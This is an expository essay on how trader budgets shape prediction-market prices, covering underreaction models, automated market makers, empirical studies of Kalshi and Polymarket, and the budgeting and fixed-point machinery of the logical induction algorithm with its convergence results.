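Suppose 100 risk-neutral traders have a dollar each, and their initial beliefs that Italy will beat Denmark range evenly from 0 to 1. Without any news, the price of an Italy share is 50 cents. Now suppose a Danish player is injured before anyone trades, and all the traders agree that this multiplies the odds of an Italian win by four. A trader who began at 0.5 should move to 0.8, so one might expect a price of 80 cents.

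At that price, though, the market doesn't balance. The traders whose beliefs started above 0.5 now have beliefs above 0.8, so they back Italy, and their 50 dollars buy 62.5 Italy shares. The other 50 traders prefer Denmark, whose shares now cost 20 cents, and their 50 dollars buy 250 shares. Italy's supporters can therefore afford fewer shares than before the good news, while Denmark's supporters can afford more.

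The price of Italy therefore has to be lower, so that some of Denmark's supporters switch to Italy. The market balances at about 67 cents. Everyone who started with a belief above one third now has a belief above two thirds and backs Italy. Their 66.67 dollars buy 100 Italy shares, and the remaining 33.33 dollars buy 100 Denmark shares. The trader whose updated belief equals the price, and who is therefore indifferent between the two sides, started at one third. Without the news, the indifferent trader would have been someone who started at one half and was less doubtful about Italy.

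With beliefs spread evenly like this, the price's log odds move only half as far as the evidence warrants. The error is smaller when traders' initial beliefs are closer together. In the family of distributions that Ottaviani and Sørensen use, the same news moves the price to 75 cents if half the traders start with beliefs between about 0.43 and 0.57.

The effect comes from limiting how much money each trader can spend. If each trader could instead buy a fixed number of shares at any price, the same traders would back Italy before and after the news, and the price would go to 80 cents. Kelly bettors have no fixed budget, but they also underreact because what they can stake depends on their wealth, and their price would be about 72 cents. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that underreaction occurs whenever traders with differing beliefs become more willing to take risks as they get richer, provided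 that each trader's initial wealth is the same whoever wins. If wealth doesn't affect the risks they take, there is no underreaction.

The price's response also depends on when the news arrives. If the traders had already bet at 50 cents before the injury, the price would go all the way to 80 cents, because Italy's supporters would already own Italy shares and would gain from the rise in price instead of having to pay for it. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, only news that arrives before the first round of trading moves the price too little, and later news moves it exactly as much as Bayes' rule implies. The initial error remains in the price, however, and shrinks only as more evidence comes in. An observer who began at 0.5 and saw the price open at 67 cents would expect it to drift upwards. The model therefore offers an explanation for momentum in stock prices, the tendency of rises to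 follow rises.

Two assumptions limit how widely this applies. The first is that traders keep their initial differences of opinion and don't treat one another's disagreement as evidence. The second is that there are only two outcomes. With three or more, a price can even overreact, because the news also shifts money among the other outcomes.

### Trading with an automated market maker

In the markets above, traders bet against one another. Many prediction markets instead use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises the price of a share as traders buy it. A risk-neutral trader with enough money buys until the price equals its belief. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) studies traders with less money than that. Their budgets limit how much they can lose, as in logical induction.

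In the simplest version of the logarithmic market maker, a common design, a trader that moves the price from $a$ to $b$ gains $\ln(b/a)$ dollars if the sentence is true and $\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}$ if it is false. Moving the price from 50 to 80 cents therefore risks losing 92 cents. A trader with belief 0.8 and a budget of 30 cents can raise the price only to 63 cents. But a second trader with the same belief and budget can then raise it to 73 cents, and a third to just under 80, the same price one trader with 90 cents could reach.

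A market has what Devanur and colleagues call budget additivity if traders with the same belief who trade one after another move prices as far as a single trader with their combined budget would. In such a market, traders whose individual budgets are too small to bring prices in line with their shared belief can do so together if there are enough of them.

One counterexample uses a quadratic market maker and two contracts whose payoffs are linked. There are three possible outcomes. In the first, neither contract pays anything. In the second, only the first contract pays, and it pays $1.80. In the third, the first contract pays $6.00 and the second pays $4.20. All the traders expect the first contract to pay $2.70 on average and the second to pay $1.80.

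| | Budget (dollars) | Price of first contract | Price of second contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2.70 | 0.90 |
| After trader 1 | 0.09 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| After trader 2 | 0.56 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| After trader 3 | 0.565 | 2.56 | 1.71 |
| One trader instead | 1.215 | 2.70 | 1.80 |

Trader 1 moves the first contract from the right price to a wrong one. The trader wants to buy the second contract, which looks cheap, but with only 9 cents to lose it could buy about a tenth of one. Selling 0.3 of the first contract brings in enough money to buy 0.3 of the second. Fortnow and Sami had already shown that traders with budgets do not always move prices towards their beliefs, and this analysis implies their result.

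The three traders have $1.215 between them, but they don't move prices as far as one trader with that sum would. If the first outcome occurs, trader 1 gains 45 cents. A single trader could count that gain against its other losses in the same outcome and keep buying, but traders 2 and 3 can't use trader 1's money. Together, the three never risk more than about 93 cents.

Whether a market is budget additive depends on the pricing rule and on how the contracts are related. Devanur and colleagues prove that, for independent yes/no questions, any rule of the general type they study is budget additive if it prices each question separately. The logarithmic rule is also additive for a question with several mutually exclusive answers, and for many such questions priced separately, which was the industry standard when they wrote. It would have been additive in the example above too. The quadratic rule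 is additive for a single question with exclusive answers, but not for every set of linked contracts. Mathematical sentences are seldom independent, so the guarantee for independent questions doesn't extend to a market in them.

### Evidence from real prediction markets

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. For each group of trades on Kalshi, Le estimated a slope that is 1 if prices match how often events happen and above 1 if prices are too close to 50 cents. The slope averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 when more than a month remained. At a slope of 1.32, with no general tilt towards "yes" or "no", events priced at 70 cents happen about 75 percent of the time. Prices of political contracts were further off. A week before the result, a price of 70 cents corresponded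 to a probability of about 83 percent.

Wealth limits could account for some of this. Ottaviani and Sørensen's model predicts more underreaction where opinions differ more, as they presumably do in politics. Long contracts also tie up capital. A trader who can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere will pay only about 95 cents for a share that is certain to pay 1 dollar in a year, so favourites are priced too low. Page and Clemen (2013) gave this explanation for similar errors on InTrade, an earlier exchange, where the errors disappeared as contracts neared their end.

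The evidence on trade size fits less well. If lack of money were the main problem, one might expect large trades to have more accurate prices. In Kalshi's political markets, however, the slope was 1.19 for single-contract trades and 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts. Le found no such difference in sports, and the difference on Polymarket did not hold up once the analysis allowed for many trades being in the same contract. These data do not identify the traders, so a large trade need not come from a rich trader. Weather prices within two days of the result were too extreme, which is the opposite of underreaction. Averages over all contracts can hide such differences, as *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) also points out.

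In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found large pricing errors in the last few days of contracts, which tied-up capital can hardly explain. They collected 313,972 prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts, all from the last ten days before closing. Buyers of shares costing 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent of their money on average, while shares above 50 cents earned a small profit. The bias was no weaker where the average trade was larger.

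Fees explain part of these losses. Whelan, in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, shows that fees can make longshots a worse buy than favourites even when prices without fees would equal the true probabilities. But Kalshi's prices were biased before fees too. In Bürgi and colleagues' model, disagreement between traders reproduces the pattern only if traders also overrate small chances slightly, for instance by treating a 5 percent chance as about 9 percent. Every trader in the model has the same fixed stake, so it doesn't test whether differences in wealth could have the same effect as this overrating.

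A rich trader who noticed the bias could not easily have removed it. People who posted offers and ended up with shares costing 50 cents or more earned 2.6 percent on average, but the standard deviation of their returns was 33 percent. There was also little to buy at the best price. In one inflation market that Bürgi and colleagues describe, only $33.60 worth of shares was available at that price.

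## How does the logical induction algorithm limit what each trader can lose?

In logical induction, the traders are programs with no money of their own, unlike traders on an exchange such as Kalshi. The algorithm that sets the prices also limits how much each trader can lose. Garrabrant and colleagues build it from three subroutines. Budgeter keeps a trader's losses within a given budget, TradingFirm combines all the budgeted traders into one large trader, and MarketMaker finds prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing.

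### Why the test has to count losses

Without a floor on losses, double-or-nothing betting on the digits of pi would exploit correct prices, and a similar strategy would defeat any prices. Suppose the deductive process never proves or refutes some sentence. One trader buys 1 share of it on the first day, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and so on, while another trader sells the same numbers. On a day when the price is $p$, the buyer gains $1-p$ per share in plausible worlds where the sentence is true, and the seller gains $p$ per share in plausible worlds where it is false. These gains add up to 1 dollar, so each day at least one trader gains 50 cents or more per share in its favourable worlds. Over infinitely many days, the net worth of at least one trader therefore grows without limit in those worlds.

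If the price stays at 50 cents, the buyer owns 1,023 shares after ten days. It is ahead by $511.50 in worlds where the sentence is true and behind by the same amount in worlds where it is false. A test based only on gains would count this as exploitation, and no reasoner could pass it.

Because of the limit on losses, some traders that profit from real pricing mistakes don't count as exploiting the market. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader in a market where a price swings up and down forever. It buys 10 shares when the price is low and sells them when it is high, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. If the price swings between 40 and 60 cents, the trader makes 2 dollars, then 20, then 200. But its worst-case net worth is −4 dollars while it holds the first batch, −38 while it holds the second and −378 while it holds the third. Its possible losses grow without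 limit, so it doesn't exploit the market under the definition, even though the prices are plainly wrong. The definition can exclude this trader because a more careful one can exploit the same mistake by trading a single share, which gains 20 cents per swing and never risks more than 40 cents.

The definition of exploitation requires a trader's losses to be limited but does not specify the limit. The algorithm cannot calculate in advance how large a budget a trader will need, because that depends on future prices and on when proofs arrive. It therefore runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. If a trader's losses are limited, at least one copy has a budget large enough never to restrict its trades.

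### Budgeter

Each day, Budgeter compares the trade that a trader proposes with what the trader can still afford to lose. For each plausible world, it divides what the trade would lose there by what the trader has available there, which is its budget plus its net worth so far. Let $r$ be the largest of these ratios. If $T_n$ is the proposed trade on day $n$, the copy with budget $b$ makes the trade

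$$B^b_n = \frac{T_n}{\max(1,\,r)}.$$

If the trader can afford the loss in every plausible world, $r$ is at most 1 and the trade goes through unchanged. Otherwise, Budgeter divides the trade by $r$.

Before using the formula, Budgeter checks whether the original trader, without any budget, had a worst-case net worth of $-b$ or less on any earlier day. If so, the copy makes no trade today or on any later day.

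For example, suppose a trader buys one share of a sentence A at 50 cents on each of the first three days. Its worst-case net worth is then −1.50 dollars, in worlds where A is false. On day 4 it proposes to buy two more shares at the same price, which could lose another dollar. The copy with a budget of 2 dollars has only 50 cents left in those worlds, so $r$ is 2 and Budgeter halves the trade to one share. The copy's worst-case net worth falls to exactly −2 dollars. Budgeter stops the copy from trading from day 5 onwards, because the original trader would have bought both shares and fallen to −2.50 dollars, which is below −2.

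| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | From day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.50 | −2.50 | trades |
| Budget 1 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | shut out (since day 3) |
| Budget 2 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.50 | −2.00 | shut out |
| Budget 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.50 | −2.50 | trades |

The table gives worst-case net worth in dollars after each day's trading. The copy with a budget of $3 has $1.50 available on day 4, so it buys both shares and keeps trading as if it had no budget.

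Budgeter scales down a copy's trades on at most one day. If it has to reduce them, the original trader has gone past the limit, and the copy makes no trades from the next day on. Before the reduction, the copy trades exactly like the original, so Budgeter can use the original's record to calculate how much of its budget the copy has left.

The net worth of a copy with budget $b$ can never fall below $-b$ in any plausible world. Budgeter scales each trade so that it loses at most what the copy has available, and once Budgeter stops a copy from trading, the copy's holdings stay the same. Later proofs only remove plausible worlds, so they cannot lower the copy's minimum net worth across those worlds.

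Budgeter applies the limit separately in each world, to everything the trader holds. Suppose that on day 4 the trader had instead proposed to buy two shares of "not A" at 50 cents. This trade could also lose a dollar, but only in worlds where A is true, and the trader is already 1.50 dollars ahead in those worlds. With a budget of 2 dollars, Budgeter would allow the whole trade, which would raise the trader's worst-case net worth from −1.50 to −0.50 dollars.

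*Market Logic I*, a blog post that sketches a similar market, has a cruder rule. A trader must keep 1 dollar on hand for every share it has sold, in case the price rises to 1 dollar. If it sells one share of A and one of "not A", it needs 2 dollars, although in ordinary logic it can never owe more than 1. The post avoids assuming any particular logic, so its basic rule cannot use the connection between A and "not A".

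### TradingFirm

TradingFirm needs a list of every polynomial-time trader, but no program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. The list therefore contains every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. TradingFirm runs the program until the limit, and if the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trade that day. Every polynomial-time trader is on the list, paired with a limit that gives it enough time.

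The trader in place $k$ starts on day $k$, so there are only $n$ traders to consider on day $n$. TradingFirm multiplies the trades of each copy by a weight and adds them up:

$$\text{TradingFirm}_n=\sum_{k}\sum_{b}2^{-k-b}\,B_n^{b,k},$$

where $B_n^{b,k}$ is the trade of trader $k$'s copy with budget $b$. The tenth trader's copy with a budget of 3 dollars has a weight of $2^{-13}$, or 1/8,192. If the copy orders 1,000 shares, TradingFirm orders about 0.12 of a share on its behalf.

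The weights add up to 1, and they keep the total risk small. A copy with budget $b$ can lose at most $b$ dollars, which costs TradingFirm at most $b\,2^{-k-b}$. The budgets grow by 1 dollar at a time while the weights halve, so the sum over all copies is finite:

$$\sum_k 2^{-k}\sum_b b\,2^{-b}=1\times 2=2.$$

Infinitely many copies, with no limit on the size of their budgets, can together lose TradingFirm no more than 2 dollars.

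The sum covers infinitely many budgets, but TradingFirm can still compute it. By day $n$ there is a computable limit on how much any active trader could have lost. A trader's copies with budgets above that limit have all traded identically, so TradingFirm adds up their weights and treats them as a single copy.

The weight of a copy in TradingFirm stays the same until Budgeter shuts the copy out, whereas a Kelly bettor's share of the money changes with every outcome. A trader that has made money can afford larger orders, but its influence grows only if its program places them.

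### MarketMaker

The traders see today's prices before they trade, but those prices also depend on what the traders do. The algorithm avoids this circularity by having TradingFirm output a schedule rather than a finished trade. The schedule specifies how many shares it would buy or sell at any prices the reasoner might list. MarketMaker uses the schedule to choose the prices, and then the trade takes place.

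To find suitable prices, Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that takes a list of prices and raises each sentence's price by the number of shares TradingFirm would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number TradingFirm would sell. It then sets any price above 1 dollar to 1 dollar and any negative price to zero. The adjustment moves prices in the right direction, although adding a number of shares to a price makes no sense as accounting.

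MarketMaker has to find prices that this adjustment doesn't change. *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017) calls these the trader's "fair prices". At these prices, TradingFirm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, so it cannot make money whatever turns out to be true.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. By this theorem, every continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself leaves at least one point in place. Prices for ten sentences, each from 0 to 1, are a point in a ten-dimensional cube.

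This theorem is why traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. Suppose a trader buys one share if the price is below 60 cents and sells one if it is 60 cents or more. The adjustment sends every price below 60 cents to 1 dollar and every other price to zero, so no price stays in place. If the order instead falls smoothly from one share bought at 59 cents to one share sold at 61 cents, the trader does nothing at 60 cents, and the price can stay there. Continuous traders can therefore only approximate a sharp threshold. *Market Logic I* avoids this limitation with Kakutani's more general fixed-point theorem, which allows a sharp threshold if the strategy leaves open what the trader does at the threshold itself.

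Budgeter must not introduce jumps either, which is a reason to scale trades down instead of rejecting them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) restate the algorithm in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* with a simpler check that cancels any trade the trader can't afford in some plausible world. This all-or-nothing check can leave a market with no suitable price, although they write that the change makes no difference. Suppose one trader has 1 dollar and orders two shares at any price, while another offers one share at any price. Up to 50 cents, the first trader can afford its order, and the two together buy one share. Above 50 cents, the check cancels the order, and the two together sell one share, so no price from 0 to 1 dollar is suitable. With Budgeter's formula, the first trader's order shrinks gradually as the price rises, until at 1 dollar the trader buys exactly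 the one share on offer.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so MarketMaker looks for an approximation. It tries finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which TradingFirm's trade on day $n$ gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world. The search always ends because the trade's value varies continuously with the prices, so any prices close enough to the exact fixed point meet this limit. The limit applies to the whole trade, so larger orders require more precise prices. If TradingFirm's only trade on day 10 is to buy 1,000 shares of one sentence, the price must be within about 0.0001 cents of 1 dollar.

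The daily limits are half a dollar, a quarter, an eighth and so on. They add up to less than 1 dollar over any number of days, so TradingFirm's total gain stays below 1 dollar in every world.

### Why no trader can exploit these prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting prices form a logical inductor by supposing that some polynomial-time trader exploits them and deriving a contradiction.

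Suppose a trader with limited losses and unlimited gains is at position $k$ on TradingFirm's list. TradingFirm ignores its trades before day $k$, but this changes its net worth by only a limited amount, so its losses are still limited and its gains still unlimited. Let $b$ be a whole number greater than the most it ever loses after this change. Budgeter never interferes with the copy that has budget $b$, so that copy's gains are also unlimited. TradingFirm makes the copy's trades at a fixed positive weight of $2^{-k-b}$, so the weighted gains are unlimited too. All the other copies together can lose at most 2 dollars, so TradingFirm's own gains are unlimited. But MarketMaker keeps those gains below 1 dollar, so no such trader exists.

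The argument depends on the budgets. Suppose TradingFirm combined two traders of equal weight without budgets, and one gained a dollar a day while the other lost a dollar a day. Their total would stay at zero, so MarketMaker would not need to change its prices, even though the first trader was exploiting them. With budgets, the second trader's copies drop out one after another as they exhaust their budgets, so their losses offset less and less of the first trader's gains, and the total rises.

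The copies and weights are specific to this algorithm, since the logical induction criterion itself includes only a floor on losses. A different algorithm could satisfy the criterion without simulating a market. According to *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, however, for any logical inductor, some prediction market produces the same prices.

### A cap on each copy's profit

The proof also implies a limit on how much any one copy can ever make. Let $G$ be the net worth of trader $k$'s copy with budget $b$, on any day and in any plausible world. The copy contributes $2^{-k-b}G$ to TradingFirm's net worth, and the other copies take away at most 2 dollars. The total is less than 1 dollar, so

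$$2^{-k-b}\,G-2<1,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad G<3\cdot 2^{k+b}.$$

This cap follows from two of the paper's lemmas, one limiting TradingFirm's gain to 1 dollar and the other limiting the remaining copies' losses to 2 dollars.

| Place on the list | Budget (dollars) | Weight | Cap on profit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 12 |
| 10 | 3 | 1/8,192 | 24,576 |
| 10 | 13 | 1/8,388,608 | 25,165,824 |
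| 30 | 3 | 1/8,589,934,592 | 25,769,803,776 |

The cap doubles with each extra dollar of budget and with each place further down the list. It therefore depends on the order of the list, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave open. A copy may make far less than the cap or lose its whole budget.

For traders that need large budgets, the cap is too high to be a useful limit. The "1+1=2" trader risks 49.50 dollars, so the smallest whole-dollar budget that doesn't restrict its trades is 50 dollars. If it is tenth on the list, the cap is about 3.5 quintillion dollars, which would take about 19 quadrillion years to reach at 50 cents a day.

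A more cautious version of the same strategy gives a much lower limit. A trader that buys a fiftieth of a share each day risks 99 cents, which fits within a budget of 1 dollar. If this trader is in place 12, its profit stays below 24,576 dollars, so the full-sized strategy could make at most fifty times that, about 1.2 million dollars, from day 12 onwards. The best limit on the cost of a mistake comes from the trader that exploits it with the best combination of a low budget and an early place.

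The enormous caps also come partly from the choice of weights. The proof requires only that every copy has a positive weight and that the budgets, multiplied by their weights, add up to a finite sum. TradingFirm could instead use the weights

$$\frac{1}{k(k+1)}\cdot\frac{1}{b(b+1)(b+2)}.$$

All the copies together could then lose at most 50 cents, and the cap would be $1.5\,k(k+1)\,b(b+1)(b+2)$. For the tenth trader, the cap would be 9,900 dollars at a budget of 3 and about 22 million dollars at a budget of 50. The existence proof does not require weights that halve at each step, though they are simple to work with.

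### How proofs release capital

Because Budgeter checks a trader only against worlds that are still plausible, a proof can increase what the trader may spend. In the example with sentence A, the copy with a budget of 3 dollars owns five shares after day 4 and has 50 cents left to lose. If the process then proves A, the shares are worth 5 dollars in every plausible world, so the copy has gained 2.50 dollars and has 5.50 dollars available. If the process refutes A instead, the copy permanently loses the 2.50 dollars it spent.

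A proof can release a trader's capital without settling any of its bets. A proof of "P or Q" does this for a trader that owns shares of both, and a proof that P and Q are not both true does it for a trader that has sold both. Before the second kind of proof, a trader that sold one share of each at 30 cents might owe 2 dollars, so its worst-case net worth is −1.40 dollars. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that once the process has produced the proof, one share of each is worth at most 1 dollar in total. The seller then owes at most 1 dollar, and its worst case rises to −0.40 dollars.

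The copy with a budget of 2 dollars stays in the market only if the process proves A by day 4, when the copy buys its last share of A. If the proof comes on day 5, the copy's four shares are worth 4 dollars, a profit of 2 dollars, but it still never trades again. If the proof comes on day 4, Budgeter ignores the worlds where A is false when it checks that day's trade, so the copy can keep trading.

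Each copy that drops out also permanently reduces the trader's influence. Trader $k$'s copies start with a combined weight of $2^{-k}$. If the trader's worst-case net worth ever falls to −10 dollars, Budgeter shuts out the copies with budgets from 1 to 10, and the rest have a combined weight of $2^{-k-10}$. This is 1/1,024 of the original weight, and the trader doesn't regain the rest even if a later proof shows that its bets were right. It can make up for the loss only by placing larger orders.

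Proofs affect prices only through Budgeter, because MarketMaker accounts for every assignment of true and false, including those the process has ruled out. Once the process has proved A, buying A cannot lose money in any plausible world, so Budgeter lets the remaining copies buy as many shares as they order. If they order large amounts whenever the price is noticeably below 1 dollar, MarketMaker must set the price very close to 1 dollar to keep TradingFirm's gain within the day's limit.

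### What the checks cost

To find a trader's worst-case net worth, Budgeter has to consider every way the relevant sentences could be true or false. The number of combinations is finite because a trader holds shares in finitely many sentences, and on any day the process has proved only finitely many. But it doubles with each additional independent sentence, so 30 sentences have more than a billion combinations and 100 have about $10^{30}$. Deciding whether a set of holdings can lose more than a given sum includes, as a special case, deciding whether a logical formula can be true at all, and every known method for that takes exponential time in the worst case.

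MarketMaker's search is even slower. With ten sentences priced in whole cents, there are about $10^{20}$ possible lists of prices, and MarketMaker may have to test each of them in up to 1,024 worlds. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because the permitted gain halves every day. Although the traders must run in polynomial time, the logical induction algorithm does not. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

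Budgeter could save time by using an out-of-date list of plausible worlds. This would be safe in one respect, because checking extra worlds can only make the limit stricter, so no copy would lose more than its budget. Garrabrant and colleagues use a check of this kind in one of their proofs, for a trader that must limit its own open bets in polynomial time. The trader treats each bet as open until a short computation confirms that the process has settled it.

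But a slower check ties up capital for longer. If a trader makes one new bet a day and the process settles each bet the next day, the trader never has more than a couple of bets open, so a small budget is enough. If Budgeter received each result after an ever-longer delay, the number of bets it treated as open would keep growing until the trader had used up any budget. The existence proof would then fail at the step that finds a copy with a large enough budget.

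## How do budgets affect whether prices converge, and how long errors last?

In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence converges to a fixed value, even if the deductive process never proves or refutes the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues derive this theorem from the logical induction criterion alone. However, the theorem does not limit how long convergence takes, and limited budgets are one reason a price can stay wrong for a very long time after a trader has spotted the error.

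### Why prices stop swinging

If a price never settled, it would fall below some level, say 40 cents, and rise above a higher one, say 60 cents, infinitely often. A trader could buy below 40 cents, sell above 60 and gain at least 20 cents a share on every swing.

The trader also has to control how many shares it holds, or its possible losses may grow without limit, like those of the earlier trator that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000. A trader that buys one share on every day when the price is low can unintentionally do the same, if the price stays low for 10 days the first time, 100 the second and 1,000 the third.

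Garrabrant and colleagues repair the strategy by having the trader keep between 0 and 1 share at all times. If $H_{n-1}$ is the amount it holds after yesterday's trading, today it buys

$$(1-H_{n-1})\,L_n - H_{n-1}\,U_n$$

shares, where a negative number means a sale. With levels of 40 and 60 cents, $L_n$ is 0 at prices of 45 cents or more and rises steadily to 1 as the price falls to 40. Similarly, $U_n$ is 0 up to 55 cents and rises to 1 at 60. These gradual changes keep the strategy continuous. At 42.5 cents, a trader with no shares buys half a share, and if the price is the same the next day, it buys half of the remaining half.

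The trader buys only below 45 cents and sells only above 55, so every trade is at least 5 cents a share better than trading at 50. Once it has bought and sold a total of $V$ shares, its cash is at least $0.05V-0.50$ dollars. It holds a full share whenever the price drops below 40 cents and none whenever the price rises above 60, so $V$ grows without limit if the swings continue. The trader never owes shares, so its net worth in any plausible world is at least its cash. It therefore exploits the market, because it never loses more than 50 cents and its gains have no limit. The same argument applies to any other pair of levels, so the price has to settle.

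This trader gets its money back by selling and doesn't need a proof, so the theorem covers sentences that nobody can prove or refute.

For the algorithm in the previous section, the profit cap also limits the number of swings. If the trader is tenth on TradingFirm's list and starts on day 10, its copy with a budget of 1 dollar can never make more than 6,144 dollars. That copy earns at least 10 cents on each full swing, so after day 10 the price can rise from below 40 cents to above 60 cents fewer than 61,440 times.

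Limiting the number of swings doesn't limit when the last one happens. Neri and Powell (2024) explain in *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* that for some sequences of numbers, a program can calculate a limit on the number of fluctuations of any given size, but no program can calculate when the sequence will settle within a given distance of its final value. The limit does guarantee quiet periods of any length chosen in advance, a property logicians call metastability. For example, among any 61,440 successive blocks of a million days, at least one contains no rise from below 40 cents to above 60. But the limit alone isn't enough to tell whether another swing will follow a quiet period.

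### Tied-up capital

Bets against other errors pay off only after a long wait. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a trader that spends 1 dollar every day on a bet that is certain to return 2 dollars, but a bet made on day $n$ returns nothing until day $4n$. By day 1,000 the trader has spent 1,000 dollars, and only the first 250 bets have paid, bringing in 500 dollars, so its worst-case net worth is −500 dollars. Its debt keeps growing by about 50 cents a day forever, even though every bet eventually doubles the money spent on it. In the logical induction algorithm, Budgeter would stop the copy of this trader with a 100-dollar budget from trading around day 200.

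The trader's debt keeps growing because its bets take longer and longer to settle. On any given day, three quarters of all the bets it has ever made are still open.

The trader can avoid the debt by waiting for each bet to pay before making the next. It then bets on days 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on. By day 1,048,576 it has won ten times and made 10 dollars, using only ten of more than a million opportunities. It still exploits the market, because it never risks more than 1 dollar and its profits grow without limit. A budget can therefore greatly slow the correction of an error without preventing the trader from eventually correcting it.

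### The return-on-investment lemma

Garrabrant and colleagues generalize this repair in the return-on-investment lemma. Roughly, the market must eventually stop offering bets that a polynomial-time program can find and that are sure to return some fixed percentage, however long the returns take to arrive.

The lemma measures an investment by its magnitude, the total number of shares a trader ever buys or sells. Buying two shares and later selling them gives a magnitude of 4. A single share can lose at most 1 dollar, so the magnitude is also an upper limit on the trader's loss in dollars. A trader $\overline T$ has a return on investment of $\varepsilon$ if

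$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\overline{\mathbb P})\Big)\ \ge\ \varepsilon\,\|\overline T(\overline{\mathbb P})\|_{\mathrm{mg}}$$

in every world $\mathbb W$ that fits everything the process will ever prove. The expression on the left is the trader's eventual net worth, and $\|\overline T(\overline{\mathbb P})\|_{\mathrm{mg}}$ is its magnitude.

Now take a sequence of traders, where trader $k$ makes no trades before day $k$ and has magnitude $\alpha_k$. Suppose that one polynomial-time program can run them all, that it can calculate $\alpha_k$ from the prices up to day $k$ by a continuous formula, and that every trader's return is at least some fixed $\varepsilon$. Then, by the lemma, $\alpha_k$ must shrink to zero.

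To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues build a single trader that copies all the others, multiplying trader $k$'s trades by a factor $\beta_k$. They first scale the traders down so that no $\alpha_k$ exceeds 1. The combined trader tracks which investments are still open and which have matured. An investment has matured once trader $k$ has completed all but a fraction $\varepsilon/3$ of its trading and its worst-case net worth is at least $\tfrac{2\varepsilon}{3}\alpha_k$. Its remaining trades can lose at most $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{3}\alpha_k$, so a profit of at least $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{3}\alpha_k$ is guaranteed.

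Checking whether an investment has matured can be slow, so on day $k$ the combined trader spends only $k$ steps on each check. Until a check succeeds, it treats the investment as open. Writing $\mathrm{open}(i,k)=1$ if investment $i$ still counts as open on day $k$, and 0 otherwise, the scaling factor is

$$\beta_k = 1-\sum_{i<k}\mathrm{open}(i,k)\,\beta_i\,\alpha_i .$$

The sum is the money already at risk in open investments, so $\beta_k$ is the unused part of 1 dollar. The new investment puts another $\beta_k\alpha_k$ at risk. Since $\alpha_k$ is at most 1, this is no more than the unused part, so the total at risk never exceeds 1 dollar. In the next table, every trader has a magnitude of one half, and the first investment matures just before day 4.

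| Day | Already at risk | β | New risk | Total at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 |

The open investments can lose at most 1 dollar between them, and each matured one has locked in a profit. On any day, the combined trader's worst-case net worth is therefore at least

$$-1+\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\sum_{k\ \text{matured}}\beta_k\,\alpha_k .$$

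The trader's losses are limited, so it would exploit the market if the sum grew without limit. In a logical inductor, the sum must therefore stay finite. Suppose $\alpha_k$ exceeded some fixed $\delta$ infinitely often. Because the sum is finite, all the investments after some day together put less than half a dollar at risk. The earlier investments all mature eventually, and from then on more than half a dollar is unused every day. Each later investment with $\alpha_k>\delta$ then adds more than $\delta/2$ to the sum, and infinitely many of them make it infinite. This contradiction proves the lemma.

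The proof works for any delay, even a billion years, because an investment ties up its part of the dollar only until it matures. An investment that never matured would tie up its part forever, so the lemma requires every investment to pay off in every world consistent with all the proofs.

### Believing theorems before their proofs arrive

The lemma leads to a result called provability induction. If a program can write down a new theorem each day in polynomial time, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ converges to 1 dollar, even if the proofs are far too long to find by then.

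Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once. Running the program on any single input proves the claim for that input, but the running time grows rapidly with the input. The claim about the $n$th input is easy to write down, so once $n$ is large enough, a logical inductor gives it a high price by day $n$, long before the program could finish. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

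To derive the result from the lemma, let trader $k$ look only at the $k$th theorem on day $k$. It buys one share if the price is $1-\varepsilon$ or less, a smaller amount if the price is slightly higher, and nothing above $1-\varepsilon/2$. The share will be worth 1 dollar once the proof arrives, so the trader earns a return of at least $\varepsilon/2$. By the lemma, the traders' purchases shrink to zero, so the price can be below $1-\varepsilon$ on only finitely many of these days. This is true for every $\varepsilon$, so the price converges to 1. The same argument with traders that sell instead of buy shows that prices converge to 0 for sentences that the process will refute.

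The same result applies to every second theorem on the list, or to the theorems in places 1, 4, 9 and so on, so the reasoner eventually believes new theorems at any polynomial rate, not just one a day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe such beliefs as timely, but their definition requires only that for each margin of error there is some day after which the prices stay within it, with no limit on how late that day can be.

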